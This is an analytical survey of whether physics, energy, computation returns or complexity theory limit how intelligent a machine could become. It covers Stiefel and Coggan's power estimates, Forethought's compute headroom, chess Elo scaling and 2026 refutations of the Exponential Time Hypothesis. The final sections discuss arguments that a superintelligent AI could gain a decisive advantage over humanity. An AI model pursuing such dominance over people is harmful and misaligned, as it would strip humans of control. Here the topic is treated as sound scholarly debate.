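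Even if the human brain were perfectly efficient, that would not put a low ceiling on intelligence, because a limit on efficiency only restricts what a machine can do with a given amount of energy. One commenter noted that the brain's power supply was limited by the calories our ancestors could find, and its size by childbirth. Neither constraint applies to a machine. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied to a similar objection that expansion takes time and resources, and that Nvidia produced fewer than a million high-end AI chips in 2023. That could delay a very large machine, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

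In April 2023, a reader offered a prize for checking Cannell's claims. He said in the announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, that he would judge entries by whether they moved the debate forward, not by who was right. The contest attracted more than 100 comments. In July, Steven Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter named spxtr won $150 each, with Cannell contributing to the prize money. Spxtr had analyzed a real coaxial cable that loses less energy than Cannell's model of wires allows. The organizer, a self-described layman who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more skeptical and concluded that the model was probably wrong. He still considered Cannell's analysis of the trade-offs in designing brains and computers important.

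### How much power would a superintelligence need?

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan base a ceiling argument on the power supply. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), they argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, although they don't consider it impossible in principle. They estimate the power it would need as

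power = E × f × G × s

where E is the power of a human brain (12 watts), f is the number of times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of humans the machine has to outperform, and s is the margin by which it has to do so. They set s to 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

Most of the result comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so simulating the 10^11 neurons of a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. They conclude that brains are 9 × 10^8 times more efficient, although 2.7 gigawatts divided by the brain's 12 watts is only about 2 × 10^8. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so they multiply by 3 × 10^4 to get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

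With this value, a machine that outperforms one human would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outperform all eight billion humans together, it would need 7.78 × 10^24 watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan counted only 8 million humans, assuming that 1 percent of people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating for everyone else. This gave 7.78 × 10^22 watts, a hundredth of the figure in the published version. Their lower estimate was 10^13 watts, because they assumed that leaving out biological detail could make a machine a thousand times more efficient.

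The larger problem is that f measures the resources needed to simulate a brain's cells and molecules on a digital computer. A thinking machine would need that much only if there were no simpler way to do what the brain does. Stiefel and Coggan assume there isn't, since they hold that equal intelligence requires equal computation and reject clever programming as a shortcut.

Carlsmith's estimates give a very different answer. The supercomputer Frontier, which Stiefel and Coggan cite, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 12 kilowatts. Even 10^21, which he thinks is probably more than enough, would take about 12 gigawatts, or 1 percent of US generating capacity.

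*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a milder complaint, that AI is "already hitting the wall of exponential energy use" for very small gains. It cites ChatGPT 3.5's energy bill of about $700,000 a day as one example. That bill covered answers to millions of users, so it is a poor guide to the power one mind needs.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had already answered a similar argument, made by the physicist Lawrence Krauss in 2015. Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Closing this gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

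In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years, and that few AI developers expect to keep current architectures. He also wrote that assuming a number of operations for the brain and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want". He calculated that at the average energy use per computing operation, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does.

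The brain's distance from the Landauer limit depends on which of its physical events count as computation, as Sandberg's own calculations show. If each synapse does as much computing as a standard detailed model of a neuron's electrical activity, the brain is within a factor of 17 of the limit. (He uses a slightly low value for the limit; the correct one makes the factor about 7.) But a study of simple model neurons suggests that the brain loses only about one bit per spike, or 10^11 bits per second in total. Erasing that many bits requires only about 10^-10 watts, so the brain would be using 11 orders of magnitude more power than the minimum. Cannell's claim faces the same difficulty.

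Sandberg also thinks it is a mistake to assume that a human and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The brain runs on 20 watts, so thinking at that power is possible, but other systems might need far more or far less. In a post accompanying the blog version of *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg writes that the energy needs of superintelligence are unclear. They could be modest if superintelligence mainly requires insight, or much larger if it requires an enormous search.

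### Forethought's estimate of practical limits

Forethought's March 2025 estimate of effective compute also covers chip production, meaning how many more chips the available energy could power.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
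| Chip production, using the Sun's entire output | about 14 instead of 5 | 32 |

The software figure of 12 orders of magnitude, one fewer than the 13 mentioned earlier, starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 FLOP, making it 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of improvement, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. By this estimate, 5 of the 12 orders would only bring AI up to the efficiency of human learning.

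The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation needs at least 8 erasures, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives chips a maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so their efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The result depends on the number of erasures and how much energy each one uses. With 512 erasures per operation instead of 10, the room for improvement falls to about 4.8 orders of magnitude. If each erasure also used Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt, it would fall to about 3. A chip at that limit would still perform about 10^16 FLOP per joule. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts would achieve 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, five times what chips achieved in 2025.

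The production figures depend on how much energy AI could use. AI chips consume 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply the supply by another billion.

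Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. Forethought also leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before AI reached any of these limits.

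## Does more computation mean more capability?

Critics of the headroom argument doubt both that machines can get close to the physical limits and that minds would gain much from the extra computation. The second doubt is more serious because it would remain even if engineers could build Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

### Loose upper bounds

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Carlsmith and Kaplan, a physicist then at Johns Hopkins University, discuss using the Landauer limit to estimate the brain's computing power. Kaplan accepted the limit but thought the brain almost certainly computes many orders of magnitude less than the limit allows. He compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

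That bound is correct, since there can't have been more than about eight billion fraudulent votes. But it doesn't help distinguish an election with no fraud from one with ten million fraudulent votes, because both satisfy it.

Kaplan was talking about brains, but the comparison also applies to machines. Lloyd's limit would hold whether the best one-kilogram computer that could ever be built reached 10^20 or 10^40 operations per second. Showing that machines can outperform the brain therefore requires evidence about machines that could work. A much tighter limit would be needed to show that they can't outperform it by much.

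Loose bounds can still refute claims that exceed them. Kaplan thought the Landauer limit was a helpful reply to people who say that nobody knows how much the brain computes, or that matching the brain would take as much computation as a very detailed biophysical simulation. Stiefel and Coggan's very large power estimates depend on such a simulation.

### Faster machines running the same algorithm

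The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent, even if it came close to the physical limits of computation, because running a badly designed algorithm on a faster computer "just means you get the wrong answer more quickly". He thought at the time that software was holding AI back, and that faster machines had mainly helped by letting researchers finish experiments sooner.

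Russell doesn't think the human mind is close to the upper limit of intelligence, and he cites Lloyd's figures to show that physics won't prevent anyone from building real AI. But he rejects the inference that a large amount of computation produces intelligence. In an interview with Aventine, he dismissed as nonsense attempts to extrapolate machine speeds to a year when computers will have more power than the whole human race. He credited recent progress to both hardware and algorithms, since new kinds of neural network had made the available computing power useful.

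How far the point about wrong answers applies depends on the algorithm. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. On simple, well-defined search and planning problems, some of these would find the best possible answer if they could run forever. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, their answers stop improving before they reach the best one. Hutter names one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make optimal decisions in any situation. It needs infinite computation, so no real computer can run it.

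### What 35 orders of magnitude would buy

Extra computation helps even a good algorithm much more on some problems than on others. The table compares a 10^7-fold increase (roughly the brain's distance from the Landauer limit) with a 10^35-fold increase (its distance from Lloyd's limit).

| Task | With 10^7 times more computation | With 10^35 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest number in a list | a list 10^7 times longer | a list 10^35 times longer |
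| Trying every possible encryption key | keys 23 bits longer | keys 116 bits longer |
| Searching every line of play in chess | 4 or 5 half-moves deeper | 23 half-moves deeper |
| The same search with ideal pruning | 9 half-moves deeper | 45 half-moves deeper |
| Predicting text, at the rate measured in 2020 | loss 2.2 times smaller | loss 56 times smaller |

To find the largest number in a list, a computer has to look at each number once, so one with twice the power can search a list twice as long. Extra power helps much less when trying every possible encryption key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If a computer can try all 80-bit keys, one that is 10^35 times more powerful can try all 196-bit keys. It would still need 2^60 times more computation to try all 256-bit keys, which are in everyday use.

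A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so each half-move (a move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result, can at best reduce the 35 moves to about six, doubling the depth of the search for the same amount of computation.

The last row uses a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and 35 of them would reduce it 56-fold. The trend can't continue that far, because some of what people write is unpredictable for any model. No one knows what a 56-fold reduction would mean for a model's abilities, either.

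Weather forecasting is more like searching for a key, because small errors grow exponentially as a forecast extends further ahead. In a comment on XiXiDu's *A Primer On Risks From AI* (2012), a user called Dmytry argued that an AI using classical computers could only square or cube today's processing power before it ran out of material in the universe. He allowed for the fourth power as a safety margin. If a forecast of T days takes a^T operations, then raising that number to the fourth power gives a^(4T) operations, enough for a forecast of only 4T days. By the same rule, going from 10^18 operations to 10^53 would make the forecast almost three times as long.

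Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that longer forecasts can also require exponentially more measurements. Computation can't replace missing measurements. But Sotala adds that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are close to those limits.

Long-range forecasting is also only one kind of capability. Dmytry expected a sensible AI to avoid long forecasts because they yield too little for the effort, and to rely on general strategies such as gathering information and keeping its options open. He thought that working on inventions would be a much better use of effort. His argument gives strong reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but much less reason to doubt that it could design better machines.

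### Measured returns in chess, Go and forecasting

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the returns to computation in five fields. In each of them, steady improvement took exponentially more computing power. Every tenfold increase went with a gain of:

- 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results (a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent)
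- a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts
- 6.7 points out of 100 in how closely simulated protein structures match real ones
- 43 percentage points in the share of BP's oil drilling that succeeded

BP's drilling also became harder by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. On these figures, the company had to double its computing power roughly every year just to keep its success rate steady.

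These returns are poor because each further gain requires ten times as much computing power as the last, but they were enough for chess programs to surpass humans. Between 1957 and 2019, programs increased the computing power they used by a factor of about 10^8 and went from novice play to far above any human. In July 2021 the best program had a rating of 3547, 665 points higher than the best rating any human has achieved. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, a program level with the best human in history would have needed about 560 times more computing power to gain those 665 points and become almost unbeatable for people.

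The same rates can't hold for 35 orders of magnitude. They would add about 8,500 points to a chess rating and 235 points to a protein score whose maximum is 100. Like checkers, chess has a best possible strategy, which limits how well any program can play. The chess data cover about eight orders of magnitude, which is enough to span the Landauer gap but not Lloyd's.

Software improved over the same decades, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better programs. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess performance to computing power, and between 49 and 94 percent across the five fields. An independent estimate supports the chess result. When planning Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, its team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points.

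### Better algorithms change the returns

The usual objection to these calculations is that they hold the algorithm fixed. Deep Blue used 480 specialized processors to examine 200 million positions per second. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer with a 100-megahertz processor.

In a more recent example from cryptography, Anthropic published a new attack in July 2026 on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the bits of difficulty. For a problem that used to take 2^256 steps, that would save a factor of 2^128, or about 10^38, which is more than the gap of 35 orders of magnitude between the brain and Lloyd's limit.

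One reader made a similar objection to Dmytry, writing that nobody knows how much an AI could improve its algorithms before it needed more resources. This weakens arguments for a ceiling based on today's returns, but it doesn't show that minds can far exceed ours, because the remaining improvements could be small. Forethought's figure of 12 orders of magnitude from software is only a rough estimate.

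### Complexity theory and the October 2026 refutation

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, might seem to set a firmer limit. Russell gives the example of coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. For some maps with a million regions, this might take about 2^1000 steps. Summit, a leading supercomputer when he was writing, would need 10^275 years. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, though 10^33 times faster, would still need 10^242 years.

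In Russell's view, complexity limits how close any mind can get to perfect decisions, but a machine could fall well short of perfect and still be far more capable than a person. There is no reason to think that humans can solve the problems that are too complex for machines, so both have to settle for answers that are far from perfect. Russell expects this to remain true however powerful machines become.

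Estimates like the one for the map also depended on unproven assumptions. Many relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the assignments takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that every method takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) argues against it.

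OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a separate refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, along with a computer-checked version of the result. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

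Any limit that assumed the hypothesis has now lost its support. One such limit is that no method for coloring maps could do much better than Russell's figure, in which 1,000 is the square root of a million.

So far this has had no practical effect. The square root of log n grows so slowly that it is only about 4 when n is a million. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility on problems with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the Bekenstein bound limits a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to about 10^42 bits of memory. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help. Szeider's calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and later algorithms may be useful at smaller sizes.

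P versus NP, the best-known open question in the field, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't settle the question. If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, though it might still be too slow to use. If P and NP differ, no such method exists, but the hardest cases might become impractical only at very large sizes. A ceiling based on P ≠ NP would also depend on an unproven assumption.

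The discovery is relevant to Russell's point about algorithms because it depended on how well the model chose what to try. Leaving aside the computation used to train it, the model produced 14 million tokens of output, perhaps ten million words. There are far too many possible texts of that length to search exhaustively.

### Speed, quality and power

Hutter uses a thought experiment to separate the speed of a mind from the quality of its thinking. If a simulated society and its whole environment run a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no difference and make the same decisions. If only one inhabitant speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve. But the improvement may stop once it has extracted everything useful from the information it has.

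Adding more minds may not help either. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

Measuring quality is difficult too. Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score it from 0 to 1 by averaging an agent's performance over all of them. This scale has a maximum, so nothing can be a thousand times more intelligent than an agent that scores 0.5. But converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) keeps agents in the same order and turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. The distance between humans and the maximum can therefore look small or unlimited, depending on the scale. Hutter finds the original scale more natural and doubts that humans are near the top of it, although he can't rule it out.

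Even a large gain in intelligence might not bring a similar gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who responds to Bostrom's argument that small differences between human and ape brains had major consequences. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

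In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that human intelligence is only slightly above the level needed to accumulate knowledge over generations, and that most of our power comes from that knowledge. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If both are right, a little extra intelligence can bring much more power once it crosses a threshold, so power is a poor measure of intelligence. We also don't know whether another such threshold exists above the human level.

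In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could gain a decisive advantage by being strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other societies without having different brains. The example shows that a limited advantage can be decisive, but it also supports Davis's view that power and intelligence do not always go together. The Spanish advantage lay in technology and organization, with considerable help from disease and local allies.

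XiXiDu's primer makes the stronger claim that history shows even the slightest advance can let one group dominate others. A commenter objected that groups with inferior technology have sometimes resisted quite successfully. Hutter suggests that a tiny difference in intelligence might decide which near-perfect agents survive, as split seconds decide a race, but he calls the analogy weak.
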